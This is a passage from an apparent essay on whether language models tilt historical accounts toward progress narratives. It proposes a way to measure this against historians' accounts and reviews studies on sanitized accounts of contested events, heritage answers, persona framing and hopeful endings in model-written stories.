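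Pinker's evidence on war is weaker. He ranked history's worst atrocities by their share of the world's population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China came first, with 36 million deaths, equivalent to 429 million at the mid-twentieth-century population, and the Second World War came ninth. But the 36 million is the drop between two Chinese censuses, and historians of China think much of it occurred because the government could no longer count all its subjects. In *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), a collection edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale, historians object to Pinker's handling of sources for several periods. They also say he gives too little weight to colonial violence and to harms that leave few statistics.

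Part of the dispute can't be resolved with better sources. The Second World War killed more people than any earlier war. Pinker prefers rates to totals because a rate gives a person's chance of being killed, but someone who thinks each death matters equally may prefer the total. It's also unclear whether the relative peace among states since 1945 is more than luck. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, calculated in 2018 that it would have to last about another century before we could confidently tell.

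A chatbot would be right to report that homicide fell in Europe, but it would be going well beyond what historians agree on if it described humanity as growing steadily more peaceful. "The history of violence" is too broad to judge as a whole, so test questions should cover events and trends that each have dates, a place and an outcome that someone could in principle observe.

### Three forms of the bias

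An answer about the Dust Bowl could lean toward progress by presenting the event itself as an improvement. It would describe the plowing of the plains as development and the storms as a setback. Bonnifield's book roughly does this, though he doesn't play down how bad the storms were.

A redemptive account admits the harm but ends with recovery, reform or lessons learned. For example, an account of the Dust Bowl might describe how dust ruined farms and lungs, then end with Congress creating the Soil Conservation Service in 1935 and farmers learning to look after the land. That ending is accurate, but such endings become a bias when a model gives them to nearly every disaster, including those that no reform followed.

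An answer can also make the present look good by condemning the past. For example, it might describe the farmers of the 1920s as greedy and ignorant of ecology, leaving the impression that people have since grown wiser. Lynn Hunt's complaint about moral complacency applies to such an answer.

Several other tendencies could be mistaken for these. General cheerfulness is a matter of tone and doesn't require a comparison of before and after. To detect it, a researcher could ask a model to describe an ordinary day in a Kansas town in 1935, without asking it to explain any change, and see whether the description is as sunny as the model's accounts of change. Sanitization means mentioning an event while omitting or softening its worst established facts. It is distinct from telling a story of progress, since an answer can give the full death toll and still end on reform, or leave out the deaths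 and still tell a story of decline. Models may also exaggerate an event's importance by calling it pivotal or transformative, but this doesn't necessarily imply progress, since a pivotal event can make things worse.

National favoritism is the easiest to confuse with a belief in progress, because national stories are often stories of progress. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with the conflicting views of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favored particular countries' versions, and instructing them to be unbiased had little effect. A model that favored the United States and was asked mainly about American history would tell many stories of progress, even if it had no general lean toward them. Salnikov and colleagues also swapped the country labels in some descriptions,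 which would help distinguish national favoritism from a lean toward progress.

### A measure

For each event, researchers can collect answers from the model and accounts by historians. Other historians then read them all without knowing who or what wrote them, and assign each to one of three categories. An account is an *improvement* if the people or places it covers end up better off than they began, by the account's own standards. It is a *decline* if they end up worse off, and *mixed* if neither is clearly true or if some gain while others lose.

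Let I be the share of accounts coded as improvement and D the share coded as decline. The difference I − D runs from −1, when every account is a story of decline, to +1, when every account is a story of improvement. The model's slant on an event is its own difference less the historians' difference:

slant = (I − D for the model) − (I − D for historians)

The overall slant is the average of this figure across all the events.

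In an invented example with two events, 0.60 of a model's answers about the first event are stories of improvement, 0.10 are stories of decline, and the rest are mixed. For historians' accounts, the shares are 0.35 and 0.30, with the rest mixed. The improvement share minus the decline share is 0.50 for the model and 0.05 for the historians, so the model's slant is 0.45. The second event is one like the fall in child mortality, where the shares are 0.95 and zero for the model and 0.90 and 0.02 for the historians. More of the model's answers are stories of improvement here, but its slant is only 0.07 because most of the historians' accounts are too. The average slant over both events is 0.26.

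A model that praised every conquest and criticized every medical advance might have an average score near zero, so researchers should also publish the score for each event. They should also report the share of mixed answers, because a model that called every event mixed would score close to zero wherever historians were evenly divided.

The historians' accounts will usually be the scarce ingredient. Suppose the invented case rested on 100 answers from the model and 20 accounts by historians. Coding improvement as 1, mixed as 0 and decline as −1, the variance of a single account is I + D − (I − D)². That comes to 0.45 for the model and about 0.65 for the historians. Dividing each by its number of accounts, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.19. The slant of 0.45 would then have a 95% margin of roughly 0.38 either way, which barely excludes zero.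 Generating thousands more answers would hardly help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 historians. Spreading the work over 40 similar events would help a great deal, and would bring the standard error of the average down to about 0.03. With only 20 model answers per event it would still be below 0.04, for a total of 1,600 texts to read. (These figures treat the accounts as independent and the 40 events as the whole subject. A claim about history in general would need a wider margin.)

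Choosing the historians is harder than the arithmetic. If Butterfield was right that abridgment makes history more Whiggish, comparing a model's 300-word answer with a 400-page book would count the effect of brevity as bias. Historians should therefore answer the same question as the model, at the same length. They should also come from different schools and countries, or the measure will only show how far a model departs from one department's habits. Even a well-chosen group may share a slant, as the opposed complaints about sociology suggest. Events whose direction is settled by measurement, such as the fall in child mortality, provide a partial check on both the historians and the model.

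Using language models as the coders would save money. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use such models, mentions research in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 agreed with one another on historical texts more than human annotators did, and treats this as promising. Here it is a warning sign, because if the models share a lean toward progress, they will agree about which accounts seem balanced and the results will not show the lean. Models could perhaps do part of the coding once researchers had compared them with historians on the same texts.

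### Coding two answers

Two invented answers to the question "What was the Dust Bowl?" show how coding would work. Each sentence gets a plus if it reports a gain, a minus if it reports a loss and a zero if it does neither.

| Answer A | Code | Answer B | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 1910s and 1920s, farmers turned millions of acres of the southern plains into productive wheat fields. | + | In the 1910s and 1920s, wheat farmers stripped millions of acres of the southern plains of the grass that held the soil. | − |
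| Drought struck in the early 1930s, and dust storms ruined crops and drove many families away. | − | Drought struck in the early 1930s, and dust storms ruined crops and drove many families away. | − |
| Most families stayed. | 0 | Most families stayed, many of them on federal relief. | − |
| In 1935 Congress created the Soil Conservation Service, and farmers learned to plow along the contours of the land. | + | In 1935 Congress created the Soil Conservation Service, and farmers learned to plow along the contours of the land. | + |
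| Harvests recovered in the 1940s, and the lessons of the Dust Bowl still guide farming today. | + | In the 1940s high wheat prices led farmers to plow up more grassland, and they later began to drain the aquifer beneath it. | − |

A coder would mark Answer A, which has three gains and one loss, as a story of improvement, and Answer B, which has one gain and four losses, as a story of decline. The opening sentences report the same plowing and differ almost entirely in the phrases "turned into productive wheat fields" and "stripped". The sentence about the Soil Conservation Service is identical in both answers, but it is the turning point in A and a remedy that fell short in B.

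Coders should judge the account as a whole and use the sentence codes to explain their judgment, because adding up the signs ignores the order of the sentences. If Answer A ended with the sentence about new plowing and the aquifer instead of its current last line, it would still have two gains and two losses, but many readers would take away a story of people who failed to learn. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) similarly labels whole stories by their arc and marks turning points within them. For instance, it labels a plot summary of the thriller *Fair Play* "Riches to Rags".

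Coders would also answer two questions that distinguish the forms of the bias. The first is whether an account that describes serious harm ends on recovery or lessons, as Answer A does. The second is whether an account compares the past unfavorably with the present, openly or by implication. An account that blamed the farmers and praised their successors might count as a decline if the story stopped in 1940, and only the second question would reveal its bias. Researchers can compare the model with the historians on both questions, as on the main one. Two historians should code each text separately. If they often disagree, the categories are too vague to support any conclusion about a model.

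### What a direct test needs

The sample should contain as many losses as gains, matched for scale and fame. A researcher might pair the spread of literacy in a country with the loss of its minority languages, or a vaccination campaign with an epidemic that officials made worse. A model does well if it describes every gain as a gain and every loss as a loss. If it describes losses as mixed outcomes but never does the same with gains, the comparison would reveal that bias.

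Models may have learned ready-made stories about real events, so some of the test material should be about invented countries. A researcher could write a short chronicle of a fictional kingdom in which the share of villagers who can read rises from 20% to 60% over fifty years, and an otherwise identical version in which it falls from 60% to 20%. The model would then explain what happened in each version. An even-handed model's two difference scores should add up to zero. If the model scored +0.8 on the kingdom that gained and −0.3 on the one that lost, the sum of 0.5 would suggest a lean toward improvement that didn't come from any real country's reputation.

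Coding both versions on the same scale avoids a problem in at least one study of forecasts. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely it was that, say, a student would pass an exam, and separately how likely it was that the student would fail. Their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. They interpreted a positive score as optimism, and found positive scores in 14 of the 16 models. But a model that overrates whatever outcome the question mentions would also score above zero. Their opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which would count as pessimism under their labels. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the models are inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies by model, than that they are optimistic.

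A test also needs several kinds of writing, because readers expect different plots from an exam answer, a museum label and a speech at a memorial. Historians would probably put some uplift in the speech too, so each genre needs its own set of historians' accounts for comparison. Researchers also have to word the questions neutrally or ask each one with opposite slants, and collect several answers to each. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports that answers on disputed topics diverged between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, and that answers varied widely when the same model was asked the same question again.

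Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, show a good way to compare base models with their trained versions. They gave seven such pairs short scenarios about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and also asked which had acted *less* justifiably. They dropped scenarios from the main analysis if the answers did not usually flip between the two questions, which left 31 of the 79. Most of the base models were close to neutral. After training, six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from neutral to strongly favoring China.

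Seven pairs is a small sample, and Bladon and Bent accept that a base model may have a preference that their questions don't reveal. This problem is worse for long answers, because a base model may drift off the question. Giving both versions the same opening, such as the title and first line of an encyclopedia entry, would make the comparison fairer.

Other comparisons of this type give different results on how much post-training matters. In *OptimismBench*, post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Whatever the score measures, testing only one family would have given a misleading picture. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, post-training made almost no difference under ordinary instructions. A Qwen base model correctly flagged 19.0% of the weaker proposals and its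 post-trained version 19.2%, while both recognized more than 92% of the stronger ones. This is evidence that post-training doesn't explain every hopeful judgment, although base models now often learn from assistant-style text too.

The test should also include versions of the model from between the first and last stages of training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports how often a misleading cue in the prompt changed an answer that the model otherwise knew. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base version to 57.7% after training on example answers, the largest change between any two stages. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after this stage, before any preference training. Researchers who compared only the first and last versions might blame the raters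 for a habit that came from the example answers.

Nobody appears to have run a test like this. The nearest is *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which asks models to write about 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions in realistic forms, including textbook passages, debate arguments and social media posts. It pairs each event with a factual account and a revisionist one, and checks which the model's answer resembles. Bonnifield's and Worster's accounts would both count as factual, so this comparison would not distinguish between them. But the events and prompts would be a good starting point if historians replaced each pair of reference accounts with a range of their own.

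## Softening and omission in accounts of contested events

Language models rarely deny an atrocity unless a user asks them to. When they get a contested event wrong, they more often mention it but leave out the worst of it, or give an official cover story the same weight as the facts. The most direct evidence comes from *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, in which Francesco Ortu, Joeun Yook and colleagues studied 500 contested events.

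The study pairs a factual account of each event with a distortion that a government or political movement has spread. For the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, the factual account is that a waste tank exploded, radiation spread across the Urals, and the Soviet authorities hid what happened. The distorted account is that there was at most a small industrial accident.

A language model wrote eleven requests about each event, including a plain question, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a fact check. Five small or midsized models, all more than a year old when the study came out, answered the 5,500 requests. Three other models compared each answer with the factual and distorted accounts of the event and voted on whether it was closer to the factual one. The researchers repeated the test with requests that pushed for the distorted account, such as a social media post defending a country against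 "false accusations". The table shows the share of answers that most of the judging models did not rate as closer to the factual account.

| Model | Neutral requests | Requests for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

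The high figures on the right mostly show that models write propaganda when people ask for it. The neutral requests are more relevant to progress-narrative bias because any slant in the answers to them has to come from the model.

The judging models sorted the answers that failed into four grades:

1. *Fully revisionist* answers present the distortion as fact.
2. *Sanitized* answers soften or omit the worst facts, for instance by calling a famine that the state caused "agricultural difficulties".
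3. Answers with *false balance* treat the two accounts as equally valid, or supply both without concluding which is right.
4. *Mostly factual* answers admit the main facts but hedge or make small mistakes.

Sanitization made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures. Only 11.5% of its answers failed, so about 6% of all its answers were sanitized. Sanitization made up a smaller share of Mistral's failures (44.3%), but Mistral failed more often, and about 14% of all its answers were sanitized. Outright endorsement of the distorted version made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of each model's failures.

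Ortu and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that sanitization is the dominant failure in all five models. Grok-3-mini's most common failure was false balance, at 44.7% of its failures. Sanitization and false balance together made up no more than 86.3% of failures in any model, so sanitization can't have made up more than 41.6% of Grok-3-mini's.

### Museum labels and fact checks

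Failure rates varied greatly with the kind of text requested. Models failed most often when asked for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least often when asked for fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters. Ortu and colleagues suggest that brevity and persuasive purposes contribute to these failures. Social media posts were limited to 280 characters and museum labels to about 80 words, whereas textbook chapters could run to 1,000 words and had to include references.

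Length can't fully explain the differences between formats, because the speeches were about as long as the newspaper articles in the test, yet only the speeches were among the four worst formats. The data records were short and did well. Their template had a field for estimated casualties, so a model had to enter a number or leave an obvious gap. A fact check also directs the model to particular claims. A memorial speech has no fields to fill in, so its writer can honor the dead at length without explaining who killed them.

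The result for debates is partly an artifact of the judging instructions. The requests were for one paragraph in favor of a disputed claim and one against, but the instructions required the answer as a whole to support the factual side, so a model that did exactly what the user asked could fail.

The paper's main illustration is a museum label about Kyshtym. The request described the event only as "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957 and didn't mention radiation. The model invented a dam failure that swept away villages and killed hundreds of people, and it ended the label with the need for safety measures in engineering projects. The label doesn't play down suffering, but it leaves out the state's concealment of the disaster and offers a lesson about engineering instead. A request this vague encourages invention, and a single label can't show how often models end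 accounts this way.

Format can matter even when a model is asked for an opinion rather than a piece of writing. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, models often reversed their position on a historical statement when asked for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two answers. Anyone reporting that a model softens history therefore needs to specify what kind of text the model was writing.

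### A test that only looks for softening

The judging models were told to accept death tolls above the reference figure and to penalize only minimization. This is a reasonable way to look for whitewashing, but exaggerated accounts could pass, so the test couldn't show that models are too harsh.

Some answers may also have been graded as sanitized because of their wording alone. The judging models had instructions to grade an answer about an atrocity as sanitized if it lacked severe terms such as "killed" or "starved". The phrase "deaths occurred" would therefore count as sanitization. That grade is often right, but a full account of who ordered what might also include the phrase.

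The researchers compiled the accounts themselves from scholarly and archival sources, mostly in English or from Western academic literature, and no historians took part. The judging models agreed on 78% of their pass-or-fail decisions but gave the same grade only 59% of the time. Adjusted for chance, their agreement on grades was about 0.35, where 1 is perfect. One judging model failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and another failed 28%. Five graduate students in language processing checked 30 answers, and the judging models' majority vote matched the students' in 86% of cases. The ranking of the five models is probably sound, since all three judging models put Grok first and Mistral last. The 54.5% figure is much less certain because it depends on the grades.

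The choice of events limits the study more than the judging does. China accounts for 100 of the 500 events, while the United States and the United Kingdom account for two each. Only twelve events date from before 1900. The study barely touches the periods and places of the Atlantic slave trade, the conquest of the Americas and the enclosure of English commons, which are the kinds of events that English-language writers have most often told stories of progress about. Most of the events it does include are crimes or propaganda campaigns of twentieth-century states, and for many, the state's own version has few defenders abroad.

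Within the sample, models did worse on events with little documentation in English. The failure rate was 38.4% for Guinea's 50 events, compared with 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union and 11.4% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models were trained on more consistent accounts of the Holocaust and Stalin's purges. If they are right, better sources would reduce some of the softening.

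### Bronzes and a statue

Museums and heritage sites present official accounts of the past in a few sentences. In *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 1,066 heritage questions to five open models with six to eight billion parameters and limited the answers to 70 words. GPT-4o and a team of heritage professionals then classified the faults. More than 65% of the answers had at least one fault, but most faults were irrelevance or mistakes of detail, which have little to do with softening.

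Asked why the Benin Bronzes, from the Kingdom of Benin in what is now Nigeria, were in an American museum, the model emphasized that the museum had "purchased" them and played down that British forces had looted them. The British took thousands of objects when they captured Benin City in 1897, and many then passed through dealers and collectors. The American museum may have purchased its bronzes, but the answer misleads because it starts the story at the sale, just as a history of the Great Plains misleads if it starts with empty land.

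The other question asked for an assessment of the removal of a Confederate general's statue, and the model presented it only as a positive step toward racial justice and equality. Bu and colleagues object that the answer left out the view of people who see such statues as part of Southern heritage and their removal as an erasure of history. Historians would probably be less troubled by that omission. The American Historical Association stated in 2017 that removing a monument changes an earlier interpretation of history and doesn't erase history itself. But the answer also treated a symbolic change as progress in itself, without giving a measure or raising the doubt that taking down a statue does much for anyone's wages, schooling or safety.

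The Benin answer softens a harm and describes no improvement. The statue answer presents the removal as progress, which only makes sense if the Confederate cause was wrong, so it shows no sign of softening. A researcher who counted both as "bias" would miss that they are nearly opposite faults.

Bu and colleagues give rates for these faults, which they call historical bias and selective narration. On questions about buildings and objects, they found historical bias in 15% of the Llama model's answers and 22% of those from the Chinese model Baichuan. On questions about customs, folklore and other intangible heritage, no model exceeded 3%. The difference makes sense, because questions about objects often raise the issue of who took them from whom. But the category covers any one-sided emphasis, so an answer that exaggerated a crime would count the same as one that hid it.

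The study links to the base versions of all five models, which have had no assistant training. This may explain why so many answers were irrelevant. It also makes preference feedback an unlikely source of the Benin and statue answers, which probably reflect the models' training text.

Other research on memory and heritage has found softening in ChatGPT itself. *ChatGPT's interpretation of contested memoryscapes* (2025), in the *International Journal of Heritage Studies*, covers the Valley of the Fallen in Spain, the museum at the former ESMA detention center in Argentina, and a monument to Salvador Allende in Chile. ChatGPT favored dominant, capitalist and government-aligned perspectives, particularly in Spanish. Governments in these countries have disagreed sharply over how to remember their dictatorships, so a government-aligned account could differ greatly depending on who is in office.

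The historian Jan Burzlaff compared ChatGPT's treatment of Holocaust survivors' testimony with the testimony itself. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports his finding that ChatGPT "ignored the extent these individuals suffered on an emotional level". A person condensing hours of testimony into a page would also leave out a lot, so we would need human summaries of the same length to know whether the model was worse. Burzlaff's warning about smoothing is still relevant, because survivors often refuse to give their experience a meaning or a resolution, and a tidy summary may supply one.

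### Accurate sentences, different impressions

Fact-checking would catch the invented dam but not the word "purchased". In *LLMpedia*, an experiment with AI-written encyclopedia articles, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show how far an account can shift without becoming less accurate. They had three models write articles from memory. For several topics, including Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, they instructed the models to write as a conservative, as a left-leaning author or in a neutral, scientific manner. They then counted words from two lists, one associated with development ("modernization", "prosperity", "infrastructure") and one with exploitation ("plunder", "massacre", "forced"). These are the average counts per 1,000 words for Dutch colonization.

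| Assigned persona | Development words | Exploitation words |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Neutral | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Left-leaning | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The neutral articles used slightly more words of development than of exploitation, but the word lists are too crude to show a small lean toward progress. The development list includes "trade", "administration" and "established", which an article on the Dutch East India Company can hardly avoid. It also includes "cultivation". From 1830 the Dutch made Javanese villages grow sugar, coffee and indigo for export under what historians call the Cultivation System, and an article that condemned it would gain a point for development every time it used the name. The exploitation list has similar problems, since it includes "resistance" and "colonialism". The models were also told to adopt the neutral persona, so its scores don't necessarily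 describe how they write when a user says nothing about politics.

Comparisons between personas are more reliable because all three sets of articles cover the same subjects and share much of the vocabulary those subjects require. The largest difference was in one model, which used 5.6 more exploitation words per 1,000 when writing as a left-leaning author than as a conservative. The personas also changed which people the articles mentioned. On the American civil rights movement, Malcolm X and Bayard Rustin appeared more often in the left-leaning articles, while Lincoln, Kennedy and Congress appeared more often in the conservative ones, so readers of the two sets would probably credit different people for civil rights.

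Accuracy hardly changed between personas. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims against Wikipedia and other sources, and calculated what share of the claims they could settle were true. Within the same model and topic, this share never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points from one persona to another. They could not settle every claim (35% were left unsettled in the Llama model's articles on Dutch colonization), and they note that their method doesn't measure omission or neutrality. But the result confirms that a model can make colonial rule look like development or like plunder while making few false statements that a checker would find.

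Grammar can also soften an account without adding an error. For example, "the villagers were killed" leaves out the killers named in "soldiers killed the villagers". *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) examines passive constructions in GPT-4o's accounts of 197 events from 2000 to early 2025. GPT-4o described each event twice, once as someone directly affected, such as a survivor of a mine collapse, and once as someone more distant, such as a government official. The ratio of passive to active subjects was on average 0.025 higher in the accounts given as someone directly affected. This difference is small, and many events showed the reverse.

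This provides little evidence about sanitization. Lamia and colleagues measured the difference in grammar between two role-played voices and did not test whether GPT-4o's ordinary accounts obscure responsibility more than a historian's would. Their category of directly affected people also includes those in control of an event. For example, a North Korean military official counts as directly affected by a missile test, so the average combines victims with people who might want to avoid blame.

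Counting passive constructions is also a poor way to measure hidden responsibility. "The villagers were shot by soldiers" is passive and names the killers. In one of GPT-4o's accounts, a survivor of the mine collapse says of lost friends, "The earth swallowed them", which is active but leaves out the mine's owners. It would be better for coders to identify who caused each harm, then check whether the account names them. None of these counts would detect a missing event, softened wording or a plot that ends in improvement.

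### Accounts that are harsher than usual

There is also evidence that models can be more critical or more moralistic than the sources people would otherwise read. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans short summaries, from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia's averaged 3.47. Readers of summaries that GPT-4o was instructed to write from a liberal view averaged 3.67, so the default summaries had about half the effect of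 the deliberately slanted ones.

The experiment covered only two events, but Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended toward liberal framing for similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. A liberal account of a race riot seems unlikely to play down the violence, though the experiment measured readers' opinions, not what the summaries left out. Liberal framing is also compatible with a progress narrative. For example, a summary that credits the students of 1968 with opening up the university would be liberal and accurate, and would also tell a story of improvement.

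*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compares articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories from human-written Wikipedia and AI-written Grokipedia. The two encyclopedias described largely the same networks of actors and relations, but Grokipedia used more conflict-oriented and moralized language. xAI, which makes Grokipedia, presents it as an alternative to Wikipedia, so it may not be typical of what models write unprompted.

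Models can also overstate how badly a group was treated. *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models rated the historical oppression of people's ethnic groups in their countries, they tended to give higher scores than experts did. Some of the errors came from confusion about identity, such as taking "Indian" in the United States to mean Indigenous when the person was South Asian. This kind of mistake raises the score even if the model rates each group's history as experts would.

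Chatbots' numerical errors can also overstate an atrocity. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) examines 666 answers that three chatbots gave in September 2023 about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Even the best chatbot matched the experts' account in only about half of its answers. When asked how many Jews the Germans murdered at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The established figure is around 33,000, so most of the range was too high. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023, but the example shows why the share of inaccurate answers doesn't measure how often chatbots soften events.

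Makhortykh and colleagues also treat moral language as a possible distortion. They looked for terms such as "horrific" and "dark chapter in history", and they warn that a chatbot ranks victims if it uses such language for only some atrocities. "Dark chapter" also implies that the chapter is over, so an answer can use the phrase to condemn a massacre and still reassure readers about the present. Lynn Hunt objected to the same complacency in her students.

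### Where the harm comes in the story

Softening a harm can strengthen or weaken a progress narrative, depending on where the harm falls in the story. In an account of enclosure, the laborer's loss of the common came with better farming, so passing over it quickly, as Macaulay did, makes the change look more like a simple improvement. In an account of abolition, slavery is the starting point, and a writer who makes it sound mild makes what Parliament did in 1807 seem less of an achievement.

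A writer can tell a story of progress without softening the harm, even when the harm was done in pursuit of that progress. An account of the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 could give the full death toll, explain that the government took the grain, and still conclude that the country became an industrial power, though its people suffered terribly for it.

Evidence that models soften harm supports the suspicion of progress-narrative bias only where the harm resulted from something the account presents as an improvement. Evidence that models describe the past harshly doesn't count against the suspicion, because overstating past oppression also makes the present look better.

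Researchers could sort the 500 distortions that Ortu and colleagues have released into two groups and compare how often models failed on each. Some are progress narratives, such as the Guinean government's claim that its Cultural Revolution created a unified nation by rejecting "feudal" and divisive traditions. Others only excuse or deny, such as China's description of its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as a self-defensive counterattack. The comparison could help show whether the high failure rate for Guinea comes from claims of progress or from a shortage of sources, which would affect both groups.

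Researchers could also check whether sanitized answers are more likely to be stories of improvement. GPT-4.1-mini gave roughly 350 sanitized answers to the neutral requests. Coders could compare these with an equal number of its factual answers, matched by type of request, since genre alone may make a memorial speech both softer and more uplifting than a fact check. If 30% of the sanitized answers and 20% of the factual ones were stories of improvement, the gap would be about three times its standard error, large enough to take seriously.

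## Hopeful endings and inflated importance in model prose

The best evidence that language models favor hopeful endings comes from fiction. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Yufei Tian, Tenghao Huang and colleagues compared the plots of real films with plots written by GPT-4. They took Wikipedia summaries of 819 recent and fairly obscure films and changed the names to reduce the chance that GPT-4 would recognize the originals. They gave GPT-4 each film's altered title, opening situation and genre, and asked it to write a plot. Sixteen people with a background in English or story analysis labeled the shapes of 440 plots, with three people reading each plot.

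The seven shapes, adapted from a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, describe how the main character's fortunes change from beginning to end. People and GPT-4 used three of them at very different rates.

| Shape of plot | Plots by people | Plots by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise ("Rags to Riches") | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Gradual fall ("Riches to Rags") | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise and final fall ("Oedipus") | 9.3% | 1.7% |

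The last two shapes made up nearly a quarter of the human plots but only 3% of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 wrote about half of the labeled plots, that 3% is six or seven stories. Another sample might well have given 2% or 5%, but it would be very unlikely to give 24%.

More than half of GPT-4's plots had a shape called "Man in a Hole", in which someone comfortable gets into trouble and finds a way out. People also used this shape more than any other, though less often than GPT-4 did. "Man in a Hole" resembles a redemptive account, while the gradual rise is closer to a progress narrative. GPT-4 overused both, so the same habit in historical writing could slant an account toward either redemption or progress.

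GPT-4 also placed the main setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did. Its main characters felt better too, especially in the second half of the story. This last finding is weaker than the others because the researchers had GPT-4 itself choose the adjectives that described the characters' feelings.

Tian and colleagues suggested, as one possible explanation, that preference training had pushed GPT-4 toward positive text. They had no plots from GPT-4's base model for comparison.

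### Newer models

The GPT-4 in the film study dates from June 2023. Much of the research on later models measures something slightly different from happy endings.

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured how early a story gives its ending away. They stopped at each sentence, had one model write 100 guesses at the ending, and had a second model count the guesses that didn't match the real one. In the last fifth of the story, 61% of the guesses were still wrong for short stories from *The New Yorker*, compared with 22% for stories by ten models near the top of a creative-writing leaderboard, whose leaders included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models also resolved uncertainty faster. The share of wrong guesses rose after a moment that made the ending harder to guess, then soon fell to 23% of its peak in the models' stories and 52% in the *New Yorker* ones.

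A predictable ending can be sad, so these figures don't show that the newer models' endings are as cheerful as GPT-4's were. *The New Yorker* is also a demanding standard. In two collections of stories by amateurs, 31% and 38% of the late guesses were wrong, which puts the amateurs closer to the models than to the professionals. The guesses also came from a language model, which may predict other models' habits more easily than people's.

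The measure is somewhat relevant to history writing, even though historians don't usually try to keep readers guessing. If every event in an account points toward the outcome, readers will probably think the outcome was inevitable. A researcher could run the same test on accounts of invented countries, where the guessing model couldn't have learned the outcome in training.

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared relationships between characters in stories by language models and by people. Two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models each wrote about 250 science fiction stories. A program marked each pair of characters as positive or negative, based on the tone of the passages where both appeared. In the average GPT-4o story, about 83% of the pairs were positive. The figure was between 62% and 69% for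 the other three models, and 47% for 168 stories by people.

The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older, out-of-copyright books, so part of the gap may reflect older tastes in science fiction. The method also does not separate the mood of a scene from the relationship between the people in it, so two friends who spend a story fleeing a monster together could count as a negative pair. Still, all four models differed from the human writers in the same direction.

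*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys 68 papers on language models and stories. It describes research by Brei and colleagues (2026) in which most of the models' characters had neatly completed arcs, regardless of model size. It also includes a study in which readers rated GPT-4's stories about as highly as well-regarded human ones for authenticity, empathy and emotional engagement, which suggests that neatness doesn't stop readers from enjoying a story and may help.

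### Happy endings without progress

A happy ending can also come from resisting change. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examines 50 responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to a request for a 1,500-word "potential American story". Most have the same plot. The main character learns that a small community is in trouble, perhaps because people are leaving or a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organizes a community event, and the town revives.

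The model wrote similar stories for other countries. In one story, set in Ghana, the young people of a village have forgotten its traditions because of smartphones and the attractions of the city, so the main character holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances.

In these stories, life in a community was once good, modern life has damaged it, and the ending restores what people had lost without improving on it. If GPT-4o-mini wrote about enclosure in this way, the villagers would hold a harvest supper and save the common. A researcher who counted only happy endings would take such a story as evidence of progress-narrative bias, even though the modern world is the threat in its plot.

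Results from one small model can't establish what larger ones do, and asking for a "potential" story of a whole country may prompt folklore. But the study weakens the argument that a preference for happy endings must lead to progress narratives, because that preference could equally lead to nostalgia, at least when the subject is a village.

### Stories about immigrants

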